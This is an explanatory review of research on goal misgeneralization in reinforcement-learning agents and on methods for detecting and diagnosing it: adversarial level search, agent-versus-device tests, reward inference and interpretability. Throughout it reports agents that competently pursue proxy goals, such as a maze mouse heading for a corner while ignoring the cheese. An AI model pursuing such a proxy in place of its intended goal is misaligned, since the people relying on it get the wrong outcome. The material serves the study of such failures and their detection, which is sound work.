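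In the same game, agents trained on random levels were more likely to pursue the dish when their view included extra grids marking it. The extra grids had little effect on agents trained with a search. The adversary increased the share of distinguishing levels by about the same amount however many grids there were.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest that the extra grids may affect how the agent responds to a level without hiding the level's high regret from the adversary. A mouse that goes to the dish and misses the cheese loses the same return, whatever made the dish attractive. This makes regret useful in a search for unknown proxies, because it can expose a proxy regardless of why the agent learned it.

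The researchers also tested whether a narrow range of distinguishing levels would be enough. In this version of Cheese in the Corner, the distinguishing generator put the cheese only in a square region around the top left corner, and the researchers varied the region's width. A region one square wide always puts the cheese in the corner, while a region 13 squares wide covers the whole maze. They then tested the agents in mazes where the cheese could be anywhere.

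Agents trained with domain randomization earned low returns at every width. The search methods raised the share of levels with displaced cheese and in some cases prevented goal misgeneralization. An agent can therefore sometimes learn to find cheese across the maze from levels where it is always near the corner. A search may not have to find every kind of distinguishing level, but success in only some cases is too weak a result to rely on.

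The smallest regions also yield a smaller share of distinguishing levels than the nominal α. A region two squares wide has four squares, one of which is the corner, so about a quarter of the mazes from the distinguishing generator still have the cheese in the corner. The effective α is therefore about a quarter lower, which adds to the difficulty of learning from such similar mazes.

### Larger mazes

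All of these experiments used 13-by-13 mazes. Mead and colleagues also tested 17-by-17 and 21-by-21 versions of their mazes with locked doors. Agents trained with prioritized level replay and ACCEL did worse when their training mazes were larger. Mead and colleagues attribute this to useful levels being harder to find at random as the environment grows.

DEGen instead trains a network to build each part of the maze as it comes into the agent's view. Unlike PAIRED's adversary, this network can receive a reward for individual parts of the maze. DEGen did substantially better than the other methods in the larger mazes, although training took about four times as long.

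These experiments did not involve proxy goals, but prioritized level replay also finds its first distinguishing level by random sampling, so the same difficulty could well arise there. DEGen would need changes before it could help in the cheese games, because the agent sees the whole maze from the start and DEGen would have to generate it all at once.

### Blind spots after training

An average over 256 random mazes can hide failures that occur only in a few cheese positions. To look for these, Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested one trained agent from each setting in Cheese in the Corner. They kept the maze's walls and starting square fixed, placed the cheese on each of 122 squares in turn, and coloured each square by the agent's average return when the cheese was there.

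These heatmaps mostly agree with the main results. Agents trained with more advanced methods, or with a larger share of distinguishing levels, reached the cheese in more positions. But some heatmaps showed blind spots, positions where the agent did badly even though it did well in others.

Suppose a mouse fails in 5 of the 122 positions and performs optimally in the rest. Its average return is only about 4% below the best possible, which is easy to miss when results vary between training runs. But its worst-case regret is close to 1. A perfect adversary would have found those positions during training and kept choosing them.

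The heatmaps cover only one wall layout and one agent per setting, so they show that blind spots exist but provide little evidence of how common they are. They also record only the return, which doesn't distinguish blind spots where the mouse still runs to the corner from those where it gets lost.

### Where knowledge of the proxy came in

The adversary had no description of the proxy in any of these experiments. It ranked levels by regret under the true goal, and even the exact estimator computed only the best way to reach the cheese or open the chests. The results are therefore good evidence that a search can find distinguishing levels without a test for whether a level is distinguishing.

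People had chosen the proxies long before the search began. In 2019, Evan Hubinger proposed a navigation task with a location as the proxy, and Matthew Barnett proposed a shift from scarce keys to plentiful ones. Langosco and colleagues turned both ideas into games. Abdel Sadek and colleagues adapted those games, built a pair of generators around each proxy, and marked the dish in several grids to produce a clearer case of goal misgeneralization.

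This preparation made the search easier in some ways. With α above 0, the researchers knew that the generator could produce distinguishing levels. In the cheese games, an agent that pursued the proxy could also lose nearly all of its return in such a level, which gave the search a very strong signal. A proxy that nobody had planned might cause only a small detour, or appear only in levels that the generator cannot produce. The researchers also used their knowledge to make the search harder, most clearly by preventing ACCEL's main edits from creating distinguishing levels.

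The agents were also still learning while the search ran. The adversary could respond to a proxy as soon as it began to reduce the agent's return, so these experiments measure how well a search prevents goal misgeneralization, not how well it would find a proxy in a frozen agent. In the long runs on Cheese on a Dish, some agents stopped pursuing a proxy they had already learned, but they were training on random levels without a search.

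The researchers also did not test whether the levels in the buffer would reveal the proxy to someone who did not already know it. They identified the distinguishing levels using rules they had written for each game.

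## How can a proxy goal be told from ordinary brittleness?

A search finds levels where the agent did badly, but it doesn't explain why. Regret is the same whether the mouse runs to the corner or gets stuck at a wall, so a tester needs another way to tell a wrong goal from a lack of skill.

Proxy goals and ordinary brittleness call for different remedies, as Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022) point out in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*. Their example is an agent that plans with two learned models, one that predicts the outcome of each action and one that predicts the reward. A better outcome model would probably make the agent less clumsy in new situations. But if the reward model is biased, the same improvement could make the agent better at pursuing the wrong goal. Similarly, more navigation practice might help the mouse that gets stuck, but might only make the mouse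 that runs to the corner get there faster.

### Agent or device

Langosco and colleagues say goal misgeneralization occurs when a policy earns a low return in the new levels but its behaviour there still looks goal-directed. To judge whether behaviour is goal-directed, they use a test from *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018). The test compares how well the behaviour is explained by treating the system as an *agent*, which here means only that it chooses actions that serve some goal, or as a *device*, which responds to each input by a rule that involves no goal.

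Let τ be a trajectory, the record of what the system observed and did. Each explanation gives τ a probability, averaged over all the goals R or all the rules d that the tester considers:

p_agt(τ) = Σ p(τ | R) · η(R)

p_dev(τ) = Σ p(τ | d) · η(d)

The weights η express how plausible each goal or rule was beforehand. If the two explanations start out equally likely, Bayes' rule gives the probability that the system is an agent as p_agt / (p_agt + p_dev). The behaviour counts as goal-directed if p_agt is larger than p_dev on average.

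Langosco and colleagues calculated both probabilities on a 20-by-20 grid. The possible goals were all the squares the system could reach, plus the true goal. They assumed that an agent usually makes a best move towards its goal but sometimes makes another, and they averaged over all error rates. They assumed that a device reacts only to the kind of square in front of it. The table gives the negative logarithm of each probability, so a lower number means a better explanation.

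| Behaviour | Agent | Device | Probability of an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goes to the goal in its usual place | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Goes to the usual place after the goal has moved | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Moves at random from an unfamiliar start | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| Goes to the goal wherever it is | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

For the system that goes to the old location, the gap of 15.9 makes the agent explanation about 8 million times more likely than the device explanation. For the system that moves at random, the device explanation is slightly better. Its score of 69 is about what chance would give, since the probability of any sequence of 50 random choices among four moves has a negative logarithm of 69.3. The test does not distinguish the right goal from a wrong one, so the definition also requires a low return.

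This trial was easy because it used scripted trajectories instead of ones from trained agents, and because random movement is the easiest failure of skill to recognize. A mouse that walks straight into a dead end and stays there would be harder to classify. The dead end is one of the possible goals, so the test could classify the mouse as pursuing it.

A single run may also be too short to settle the question. Suppose the mouse takes 12 steps to the corner in a maze with 127 open squares, with only one best move at each step. Orseau and colleagues' formulas average over error rates, which gives 12 best moves out of 12 a probability of 1/13. The corner is one of 127 possible goals, so p_agt is about 1/1,650. Their devices choose a move based on the previous move and the square ahead. If the mouse ran in a straight line, a rule like "keep going" fits well, and p_dev is about 1/1,460, slightly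 higher than p_agt and almost a tie. If the mouse turned every two steps with open squares ahead of it, no such rule fits, and p_dev is about 1 in 3.8 million, which favours the agent explanation by more than 2,000 to 1. A tester therefore needs runs from several starting squares. These would also help with the dead end, since a mouse with that goal should go there from all of them.

The result also depends on which rules the tester allows. Orseau and colleagues treat the verdict as relative to the observer. They describe a thermostat as a borderline case, because "heat when it is too cold" and "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally simple. The proxy in CoinRun may also be close to borderline, since "move right and jump over obstacles" is hardly more complicated than "get to the right-hand end".

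Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that choosing sensible weights for the possible goals is generally hard, and that the calculation quickly becomes infeasible in large environments. In most games, a tester will have to approximate the comparison with simpler experiments.

### Could the agent have reached the true goal?

Shah and colleagues add the condition that the agent must be capable of achieving the true goal in the new setting. Otherwise, the failure is one of capability. They count an agent as capable of a task if it needs little tuning to do the task well, compared with learning it from scratch. They call this definition provisional.

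The two definitions give different results for some levels. Suppose the cheese is behind a locked door, the mouse has never learned to use a key, and it runs to the corner. Its behaviour is goal-directed and its return is low, so this is goal misgeneralization under Langosco and colleagues' definition. It is not under Shah and colleagues' definition, because the mouse could not have got the cheese. Friedl and colleagues also require robust capability in their formal definition, so a lack of skill alone doesn't count.

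A tester could check the condition by briefly training a copy of the frozen agent in levels like the one the search found, and training a new network in the same levels for comparison. If the copy learns to fetch the cheese much sooner than the new network, it probably had most of the necessary skills already. But a copy that always runs to the corner never receives a reward, so it might learn slowly even though it navigates well. Showing it a few successful runs to imitate would solve this problem.

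Shah and colleagues also require that the tester can attribute some goal to the agent, meaning a non-trivial task on which the agent scores near-optimally. The task must be non-trivial because any behaviour is optimal for a reward designed to fit it. For example, a mouse stuck against a wall gets a perfect score if the reward is for staying against that wall.

### Scoring the same behaviour by the proxy reward

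Abdel Sadek and colleagues needed to show that their agents' low returns came from pursuing the proxy. They made two measurements for every combination of training method and training mix:

- the agent's true return in 256 non-distinguishing levels, to check its skills
- its return under the proxy reward in 256 distinguishing levels, to check what it was doing instead

In the non-distinguishing levels, every agent in the two cheese games earned a high true return, as did every agent in Keys and Chests except those that had never trained on such levels. In the distinguishing levels, agents that did worse at the true goal did better at the proxy, a pattern that random wandering would not produce.

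Keys and Chests has no clean proxy reward, so the researchers measured the average number of keys the mouse carried. A distinguishing level has only three chests, so a mouse that carries more than three keys is probably prioritizing key collection too much.

This check is easy to run and works well for comparing training methods. It is less informative about a single level found by a search, since the published results are averages. A mouse that wanders through the corner by chance also earns the full proxy reward, so a tester would need to know how often that happens. The tester must also have a proxy in mind before writing the proxy reward.

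The skill check is also weaker in Cheese in the Corner than in Cheese on a Dish. In non-distinguishing levels of Cheese on a Dish, the cheese can be anywhere in the maze, so a high return shows that the mouse can navigate to any part of it. In those of Cheese in the Corner, a high return shows only that the mouse can get to the corner.

### A procedure for a found level

Together, these tests suggest a sequence of steps for examining a level that a search has found. Langosco et al., Shah et al. and Abdel Sadek et al. each carried out some of the steps below, but none carried out the whole sequence. The simplest explanations come first so that a tester can stop early.

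1. **Confirm that the level is solvable.** A shortest-path program can do this, or a policy or person that succeeds within the time limit. Rerunning the agent also removes levels where it was only unlucky.

2. **Confirm the necessary skills in matched levels.** These should be as difficult as the found level but not distinguish the two goals. For the mouse, that means mazes with the cheese in the corner and a route of the same length, with as many turns and the same kinds of dead end. If the mouse fails these too, it probably lacks a skill.

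3. **Move the possible targets one at a time.** Abdel Sadek and colleagues' heatmaps, which varied only the cheese's position, provide a model for this. In the dish game, the tester can also move the dish and leave the cheese where it is. The corner cannot move, but the mouse can start on another side of it. An agent that pursues a target should change its route when that target moves.

4. **Vary details that should not matter.** In a maze, these include walls far from both routes. In CoinRun, they include the artwork. Failures that disappear after such changes suggest brittleness, whereas a mouse that is heading for the corner should keep doing so.

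5. **Compare the agent with one that cannot see the true target.** This shows how many successes are accidental.

6. **Repeat the tests on fresh levels, and on agents trained with other random seeds.** A search selects extreme cases, so the original level is poor evidence of how the agent usually behaves.

The comparison in step 5 comes from CoinRun, where Langosco and colleagues used the rate of accidental contact with an invisible coin as a baseline. Suppose a mouse gets the cheese in 12% of mazes, and a mouse that cannot see the cheese would cross the same square in 11% of them. The first mouse's result is then almost no evidence that it tends to go for the cheese, though without the baseline it might seem to be.

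Deleting the cheese from the mouse's view is a risky way to calculate the baseline, because the mouse has never seen a maze without cheese and might behave oddly. It is safer to move the cheese to the corner, as in training, and count how often the mouse's path crosses the square where the cheese had been.

The requirements of step 6 depend on the claim. The tester needs new levels but no new agents to show that a particular frozen agent pursues the corner, but must train several agents to show that a training method produces this behaviour. Langosco and colleagues report that the behaviour in each of their experiments was consistent across training seeds.

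The fresh levels should come from a generator or a set of edits that ignores the agent's return. Otherwise the tester selects levels the same way the search did. Fifty edited copies of a single maze share most of its walls, so they show how the agent behaves in similar mazes, not across the whole level space.

### Two levels with the same regret

This example and its numbers are invented. A search on a frozen mouse in Cheese in the Corner finds two mazes, A and B. In both, the cheese is 10 steps away and the mouse never gets it, so the regret is 0.991.

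The tester makes 50 variants of each maze by moving the mouse's starting square, moving the cheese and changing a few walls. In every variant, the mouse can reach either the cheese or the corner without passing through the other. Langosco and colleagues similarly left out runs of their colour against shape test where the agent had to pass through one object to reach the other.

In each variant, the tester records whether the mouse first reaches the cheese, first reaches the corner, or reaches neither within 128 steps. Brown and Young also counted three outcomes, with a limit of 200 steps, when they offered agents two objects. The tester then calculates the invisible-cheese baseline for the same variants and runs the mouse in 50 matched mazes with the cheese in the corner.

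| Measurement | Maze A | Maze B |
|---|---|---|
| Regret in the found maze | 0.991 | 0.991 |
| Variants where the mouse reaches the cheese first | 3 of 50 | 30 of 50 |
| Variants where it reaches the corner first | 45 of 50 | 3 of 50 |
| Variants where it reaches neither | 2 of 50 | 17 of 50 |
| Variants where it would cross an invisible cheese | 4 of 50 | 5 of 50 |
| Success in matched mazes | 49 of 50 | 32 of 50 |

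In variants of maze A, the mouse is pursuing a proxy goal. It reaches the corner first in 90% of them (95% confidence interval about 79% to 96%). It gets the cheese no more often than a mouse that could not see the cheese, and it navigates well in the matched mazes. The starting square also varied, so a fixed sequence of moves cannot explain why it keeps reaching the corner.

Around maze B, the mouse is brittle. It reaches the cheese six times as often as it would by accident, so it is responding to the cheese. Suppose that in 16 of the 17 variants where it reaches neither target, a U-shaped group of walls lies between the mouse and the cheese, and the mouse moves back and forth inside it. The mouse often gets stuck in the same kind of obstacle in the matched mazes, even though the cheese is in the corner, so it needs more practice with dead ends.

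The 17 "neither" runs need this closer look before anyone attributes them to brittleness. If they had all ended at the same unrelated object, the mouse might have been pursuing a proxy the tester had not considered. The counts for maze A also don't prove that the corner itself is the goal, because something else usually found in that part of the maze could explain them.

### Agents that do some of both

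Real agents often fall between these two cases. In Langosco and colleagues' version of Keys and Chests, the test levels had twice as many keys as chests. The mouse usually collected all the keys before opening the last chest, although it needed only half of them. Occasionally it also spent the rest of the episode trying to collect the keys in its own inventory, which the game displays in the top right corner of the screen. Pursuing spare keys suggests a proxy goal, but in the same run the mouse also shows a lack of skill by failing to recognize that it already has the keys in its inventory.

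A goal can also be partly wrong. Shah and colleagues trained an agent to collect apples and avoid monsters in a grid world, where it could pick up shields that destroy a monster on contact. Monsters were almost always present during the 25-step training episodes, so shields were useful throughout. In 200-step test episodes, the agent often destroyed all the monsters, after which shields were worthless. It kept collecting them at the expense of apples, but less than an agent that always preferred shields would have. An agent trained on 100-step episodes behaved almost exactly like one trained on 200-step episodes. Shah and colleagues place the agent trained on 25-step episodes somewhere in the middle of a spectrum of goals.

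Brown and Young's scores can measure such mixtures. If an agent's scores for two objects are s₁ and s₂, their model predicts that it will choose the first with probability 1 / (1 + e^−(s₁ − s₂)). Equal scores mean an even split, and a difference of 2 means the agent chooses the preferred object 88% of the time. Langosco and colleagues' maze agent chose the trained colour over the trained shape in 89% of 102 runs, which corresponds to a difference of about 2.1. So an agent that chooses the wrong target 70% of the time may have a stable but moderate preference. To distinguish this from erratic behaviour, a tester can check whether scores fitted to some pairs of objects predict the agent's choices between other pairs, as Brown and Young did.

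Sometimes a single fault causes both kinds of failure. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) discusses agents that propose their own targets and estimate whether they can reach them. An agent that gets this estimate wrong may fail to carry out its plan, which is a failure of skill. It may also favour a target it should have rejected, which can look like a wrong goal. According to the thesis, correcting these estimates reduces both problems.

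For mixed cases, the three counts and the baseline are more useful than a single label. If a tester needs a label, for example to compare search methods, it is best to fix the threshold before running the variants. Otherwise it is easy to choose a threshold that counts a borderline agent as having a proxy goal.

### Does behaviour settle the question?

Outside games, the distinction may be much less clear. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (Hadshar, 2023) describes a system that learned to classify tumours as malignant when there was a ruler in the picture. On more varied pictures, it failed to predict malignancy. One could call it competent at detecting rulers or bad at diagnosing tumours. Hadshar argues that wrong goals may often cause capability failures like this, and that people are unlikely to deploy systems with very wrong goals if the systems are also visibly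 incompetent.

Langosco and colleagues agree that the two failures are hard to separate in systems that learn from labelled examples. They argue that separating them is easier in reinforcement learning, because an agent's capabilities roughly correspond to its understanding of how the environment works, and its goal to its understanding of the reward. In a maze, the mouse needs the same navigation skills to reach the corner or the cheese, so a tester can check those skills without determining which target it prefers.

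This reply is weaker when the true goal requires a skill that the proxy didn't. A classifier that relied on rulers may never have learned what a malignant tumour looks like, and a mouse that could always ignore the locked door may never have learned to use the key. The agent then has both a wrong goal and a missing skill, and the two definitions classify it differently. A search should still report such a case, because training that supplies only the missing skill might leave the proxy in place.

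Nor does visible incompetence offer much protection if the proxy fails only in rare levels, since ordinary tests would seldom include one.

Hadshar also objects that behaviour cannot show which goal a system has learned, or whether it has learned one at all. In an interview quoted in the review, Victoria Krakovna, one of Shah's co-authors, said that such a system might just be following the wrong heuristic. On this view, the experiments so far demonstrate only *behavioural* goal misgeneralization.

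Shah and colleagues accept this limit, since their definition concerns only behaviour. Hadshar, too, considers the reply that a sufficiently capable system is misaligned in practice when it behaves as if it had the wrong goal, whatever is inside it. Orseau and colleagues give the example of the Go program AlphaGo, whose policy network can play well without searching ahead, merely by reacting to the position on the board. A mechanical description of the network would be a long list of seemingly arbitrary numbers, while "it wants to win" is short and predicts its play well.

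Attributing a goal to an agent can be justified in the same way, if the goal predicts behaviour that the tester has not yet seen. After examining maze A, the tester could write down where the mouse would go in 50 new mazes if its goal is the corner, and where it would go if it follows a heuristic such as "move up or left whenever possible". The two predictions differ wherever the path to the corner first leads down or right, so a mouse that takes those detours is not following the heuristic.

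Some pairs of explanations will predict the same actions in every level the tester can build, but the difference between them could matter elsewhere. Ngo and colleagues describe policies that plan towards internally represented goals, meaning that they consistently choose actions by predicting whether those actions will lead to favoured outcomes. They argue that such goals may carry over to situations far from training, and regard it as an open question how far existing agents without explicit planning work this way. A mouse that plans a route to the corner and one that has learned a large collection of local rules might behave identically in every 13-by-13 maze but differently in a much bigger one.

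## How does one work out which goal the agent is pursuing?

After a tester has shown that an agent competently pursues a goal other than the true one, the agent's runs usually still fit several descriptions of that goal. A mouse that keeps running to the top left corner might be heading for the corner, moving up or left whenever it can, or going to the cheese only when the cheese is close by. Each description predicts different behaviour in other mazes.

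### Why one path fits many goals

*Inverse reinforcement learning* infers a reward function from behaviour. In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) distinguish two reasons why watching an agent in one environment is not enough to identify its reward function.

*Representational unidentifiability* means that different rewards can lead to the same behaviour in every environment. For example, doubling every reward does not change what the agent does. Adding the same amount in every state also makes no difference in Amin and Singh's model, where episodes never end. No experiment can separate such rewards, but there is no need to separate them because the agent behaves the same way under each. An experiment also cannot rule out a reward that is equal everywhere, because every behaviour is optimal under it.

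*Experimental unidentifiability* arises when two rewards both explain what the agent has done so far but would lead to different behaviour in some other environment. In Amin and Singh's example, an agent on a grid always takes a shortest path to a square x. It may be that only x is rewarding, or that another square, y, has a smaller reward and the agent passes through it whenever this adds no steps. Moving the walls can distinguish the two explanations. Suppose x is now 11 steps away and y is 4, and the agent goes to y and stays there. With the discount factor of 0.8 from Amin and Singh's experiments, y must be worth at least 0.8⁷, or about 21%, as much as x.

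Langosco and colleagues connect this idea to goal misgeneralization, where the training levels fail to distinguish the intended reward from another reward. The tester faces the same ambiguity, because the levels in which the agent failed may not distinguish between the remaining explanations of its behavior.

### Moving right or moving to the wall

The CoinRun agent that ignored the coin could have been trying to move right or to reach the wall at the end of the level. In ordinary levels, both goals lead to the same place, so Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable. An agent whose goal is the wall should stop there, or return after passing through. The agent reached the wall 114 times and carried on through it every time. If its chance of stopping were above about 2.6%, the probability of 114 passes without a stop would be below 5%.

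The value network, which predicts the return still to come, instead gave its highest values near the end wall, before the agent passed through. In a comparison of 950 images, the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to its output. Anyone who had inferred the agent's goal from the value network would have concluded that it was the wall and mispredicted the agent's behaviour. Regret estimators that use these predictions could also mislead a tester, because the predicted return would drop after the agent passed the wall, not when it ran past the coin.

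The permeable wall does not rule out every alternative to "move right". The character always starts on the left, so the result also fits an agent that tries to get as far as possible from its starting point. Starting the character at the right-hand end would distinguish between these explanations.

Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, then tested whether it was pursuing colour or shape. The line appeared in random places during training, so position could not be the proxy. Given a choice between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line, the agent went to the gem in 89% of runs.

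Colour is the natural explanation, but each object differs from the training object in one respect. The agent might go to yellow things, avoid red ones, or favour gems for a reason unrelated to its training goal. Offering it a red gem and a red line would test for a preference for gems, and offering it a yellow line and a red line would test colour alone.

### Preferences across many objects

Brown and Young's main analysis covers 108 agents. Twelve were each trained to reach one kind of object, covering every combination of three colours and four shapes. The other 96 were copies of these, trained further on a red or black object. Each training stage lasted 3 million steps, in 8-by-8 mazes that contained only the goal object. The 276 test pairs included a colour and two shapes that none of these agents had seen.

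Brown and Young fitted the preference scores to three quarters of each agent's pairs, and the scores correctly predicted 89.73% of the remaining pairs. This average also includes agents from a larger set of 298, some of which trained with a second, unrewarded object in the maze. It excludes near-ties, where the agent's preference was below 10 percentage points, so accuracy over all pairs would probably be lower.

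The scores show why one cannot generalize from a single colour-against-shape test. An agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses to red objects, but an agent trained on a red diamond strongly preferred red objects and only weakly preferred diamonds. Crosses had the strongest influence of any feature, while black, also the colour of the walls, had the weakest.

After training on a blue diamond and then a red cross, an agent still strongly favoured blue objects and diamonds, as well as crosses. If the two goals shared a feature, the agent's preference for that feature grew stronger and its preference for the new feature stayed weaker. An agent trained on a red diamond and then a red cross had a stronger preference for red but a much weaker preference for crosses than an agent trained only on the red cross. A tester's list of candidate goals should therefore include those from earlier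 stages of training, even if the latest stage never rewarded them.

Brown and Young used one type of network, trained each agent with a single random seed, and chose to compare colour and shape. The objects appeared in random places during training, so the agents had little opportunity to learn a location proxy such as reaching the corner.

### Predicting preferences from training

Brown and Young's *latent policy gradients* method predicts an agent's preferences from its sequence of training goals. It represents the agent by a list of ten numbers, w. An object's features, φ, record its colour and shape, and its value to the agent is

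v = φ · Sw

The matrix S describes how much training on each feature affects the value of that feature and the others. When the agent meets two objects, the predicted probability of reaching each one is proportional to the exponential of its value. Reaching neither has a fixed value of 0.

To simulate a stage of training, the method adjusts w to make the agent more likely to reach that stage's goal. A setting τ keeps the probability from rising all the way to 1. The next stage starts with the resulting w. If there was no other object in the maze, a completed stage ends with

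w = w₀ + ((1/τ − v₀) / ‖Sᵀφ‖²) Sᵀφ

where φ describes the training goal, w₀ is the list of numbers before the stage, and v₀ is the goal's value at that point. Training raises the goal's value to 1/τ and also changes the values of objects that resemble it, as measured by S. All 298 agents share the same 57 fitted numbers: 55 in S, τ, and a common starting value for w. Each agent's network has 4.8 million parameters.

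For an agent trained only on a red cross, the published fit assigns a value of about 0.83 to a green cross and about −0.94 to a red diamond. It predicts that in a maze with both, the agent will reach the green cross 62% of the time, the red diamond 11%, and neither 27%. For an agent trained on a red diamond, the equivalent choice is between a green diamond and a red cross. The fit predicts a nearly even three-way split in that case, so a few runs would reveal little about whether colour or shape matters more.

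The method predicted the preferred object in 87.71% of pairs when Brown and Young counted "neither" as a possible outcome, and in 79.03% when they compared only the two objects. Leaving out "neither" cannot change which object the method favours. The lower figure probably includes more pairs in which the agent seldom reached either object, which makes its preference harder to measure.

Brown and Young also used KL divergence to measure how far the predicted probabilities were from the observed ones. The full method scored 0.151 (lower is better), compared with 0.368 for treating every goal as equally likely and 0.204 for a version that considered only the last training goal. A version that ignored the order of the goals scored 0.153, so order explained little of the overall variation, though it can matter a lot for particular agents. When they fitted the method only to agents with one stage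 of training, it scored 0.185 on agents with two stages, still far better than the 0.378 for treating every goal as equally likely.

Brown and Young did not use these predictions to guide a search, but a tester could do so before running an agent, by ranking pairs of objects by how strongly the method predicts a preference for the wrong one and trying the highest-ranked pairs first. The predictions could also supply starting probabilities for the candidate goals. The main obstacle is the amount of data needed to fit the method, which was about 8.2 million test episodes for the 298 agents. That is more reasonable for a developer who trains many similar agents than for someone testing just one. The method also cannot rank levels by a feature that nobody included.

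### Looking inside the policy

Some agents don't pursue a single goal. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied a mouse that Langosco and colleagues had trained with the cheese in a 5-by-5 region at the top right. They examined about 5,000 mazes in which the mouse had to choose at some square between a path to the cheese and a path to the top-right corner.

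The mouse reached the cheese in 71.4% of these mazes, so always predicting "cheese" would be right that often. A prediction based on three distances was right 82.4% of the time. These were the distance from the cheese to the corner, and both the straight-line distance and the number of steps from the decision square to the cheese. Straight-line distance helped predict the mouse's choice even after accounting for the number of steps. "Cheese if it is near, otherwise the corner" therefore describes the mouse's behavior better than either goal alone, although many of its choices remain unexplained.

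Mini and colleagues then looked at a layer about halfway through the network and found that 11 of its 128 channels, each a grid of activations, tracked the location of the cheese. They replaced the activations in these channels with ones from another maze. This changed the mouse's most likely move at the decision square in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese was somewhere else in the other maze, but in only 11% when it was in the same place. Setting just one of the layer's 32,768 activations to a high value often sent the mouse towards the corresponding part of the maze.

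These results show that the network represented and used the cheese's position, even though the mouse sometimes ran to the corner instead. The edits controlled the mouse less well than moving the cheese did, so other parts of the network probably represent the cheese's position too. This kind of study can confirm a suspected goal more directly than observing behaviour can, but the researchers already knew to look for cheese.

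A decision tree can be easier to inspect because a person can read its rules. In the wall-following case study in *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent*, the tree checked what was on nearby squares. Its rules were to keep an empty space on the left and avoid stepping into lava. None of these rules led the agent to look for the goal or find a way around the lava.

The rules suggested that the agent would fail if the layout changed, and it did get stuck when the goal or the lava moved. Policies that people could not read behaved the same way. Retraining with the goal and lava in random positions produced a tree that recognized the goal and solved the new layouts. The thesis classifies the original behaviour as goal misgeneralization, but it looks closer to brittleness, because an agent that gets stuck is not competently pursuing another goal.

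The tree was a reliable guide because it was the policy itself. Other methods train a neural network and then convert it into a tree, which can behave differently from the network. In the thesis's experiments, these converted trees often performed much worse than the original networks. Such a tree might suggest a candidate goal, but the tester would have to check that goal against the original agent.

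Readable rules can also suggest explanations that nobody had considered. In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) built policies for Atari games that identify objects, calculate relations between them, such as distance, and then choose an action with a decision tree. In Pong, the policies revealed that an agent could position its paddle by watching the opponent's paddle instead of the ball. This works because the opponent is programmed to follow the ball, so its paddle roughly shows where the ball is.

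Delfosse and colleagues made the opponent invisible but left it active, and ordinary neural network agents could no longer catch the ball. Earlier maps of which parts of the image mattered to these agents had suggested sensible play. They also built a version in which the opponent stops moving after returning the ball, which is in principle a cleaner test because all the usual objects stay visible while the opponent's position no longer indicates where the ball is. Removing the opponent's position from the policy's inputs fixed the problem. The agent had learned to rely on a misleading cue, but its failure to catch the ball does not show that it was competently pursuing a different goal.

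### Searching for levels that separate the candidates

A search can choose these follow-up tests by scoring levels on how well they separate the candidate goals. The tester lists the candidates and predicts what an agent pursuing each one would do in many levels. The search picks a level where the predictions differ, runs the frozen agent, updates the probability of each candidate and picks another level.

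Regret is a poor score for working out which goal an agent is pursuing. If the coin is halfway along a CoinRun level, an agent that moves right and an agent that goes to the end wall both miss it, so they have the same regret whether the wall is solid or permeable. A search for high regret therefore won't favor a permeable wall, even though only the first agent would continue through it.

In an invented example, a tester has three candidate goals for the mouse in Cheese in the Corner: go to the top left corner, move up or left whenever possible, or go to the cheese if it is within five steps and otherwise to the corner. The mouse does what the correct candidate predicts in 80% of mazes, and each of the other two outcomes occurs in 10%. The mouse can never reach the cheese by moving only up or left.

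| Maze | Corner | Up or left | Nearby cheese | Expected information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese far away, clear route up and left to the corner | Corner | Corner | Corner | 0 bits |
| Cheese four steps away, clear route up and left to the corner | Corner | Corner | Cheese | 0.40 bits |
| Cheese far away, route to the corner first leads down | Corner | Neither | Corner | 0.40 bits |
| Cheese four steps away, route to the corner first leads down | Corner | Neither | Cheese | 0.66 bits |

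The last column gives the *expected information gain*, which is how much one run should reduce the uncertainty about the candidates. It equals the entropy of the outcome (its uncertainty, measured in bits) before the run, minus the average entropy that would remain if the tester knew which candidate was correct. In the maze with nearby cheese and a route that first leads down, the three outcomes are equally likely before the run, so the entropy is 1.58 bits. Knowing the correct candidate would leave an average of 0.92 bits, so the gain is 0.66 bits.

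The program chooses mazes of that type and changes the walls each time, so that every run adds new evidence. For example, the mouse might reach the corner in the first run, neither target in the second, and the corner again in the third and fourth.

| Maze | Outcome | Corner | Up or left | Nearby cheese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before testing | | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| 1 | Corner | 80% | 10% | 10% |
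| 2 | Neither | 47% | 47% | 6% |
| 3 | Corner | 88% | 11% | 1% |
| 4 | Corner | 98% | 2% | 0.2% |

The value of a maze changes as evidence comes in. After the second run, the nearby-cheese candidate is already unlikely, so a maze that separates only that candidate from the others has an expected gain of 0.11 bits, down from 0.40. By contrast, running the mouse in any number of mazes with distant cheese and a clear route to the corner would leave all three candidates at 33%.

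The 98% applies only if one of the three candidates is correct. Suppose the tester adds a fourth candidate, "something else", under which all three outcomes are equally likely. The probability of the four results is 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 0.051, if the corner is the goal, and 0.012 under the new candidate. The evidence therefore favours the corner over "something else" by only about 4 to 1. The tester needs more runs, and should check that the mouse reaches the corner about as often as the corner candidate predicts.

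### Methods that choose environments to identify a reward

Researchers in inverse reinforcement learning have built searches of this kind. Amin and Singh consider a tester who has complete control over how actions move an agent between *d* states. They prove that, if the rewards are not all equal, the tester can determine each state's reward to within ε using on the order of log(*d*/ε) environments. Rewards are scaled from 0 for the worst state to 1 for the best.

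The method first finds the best and worst states by offering the agent choices between pairs of states, which eliminates half the remaining candidates in each environment. It then offers the agent a choice between staying in another state and taking a gamble that leads to either the best or the worst one. Changing the odds narrows down that state's reward, and one environment can test every state at once. For 100 states and an error of 0.01, this takes roughly 21 environments: seven to find the best state, seven to find the worst, and seven to adjust the odds.

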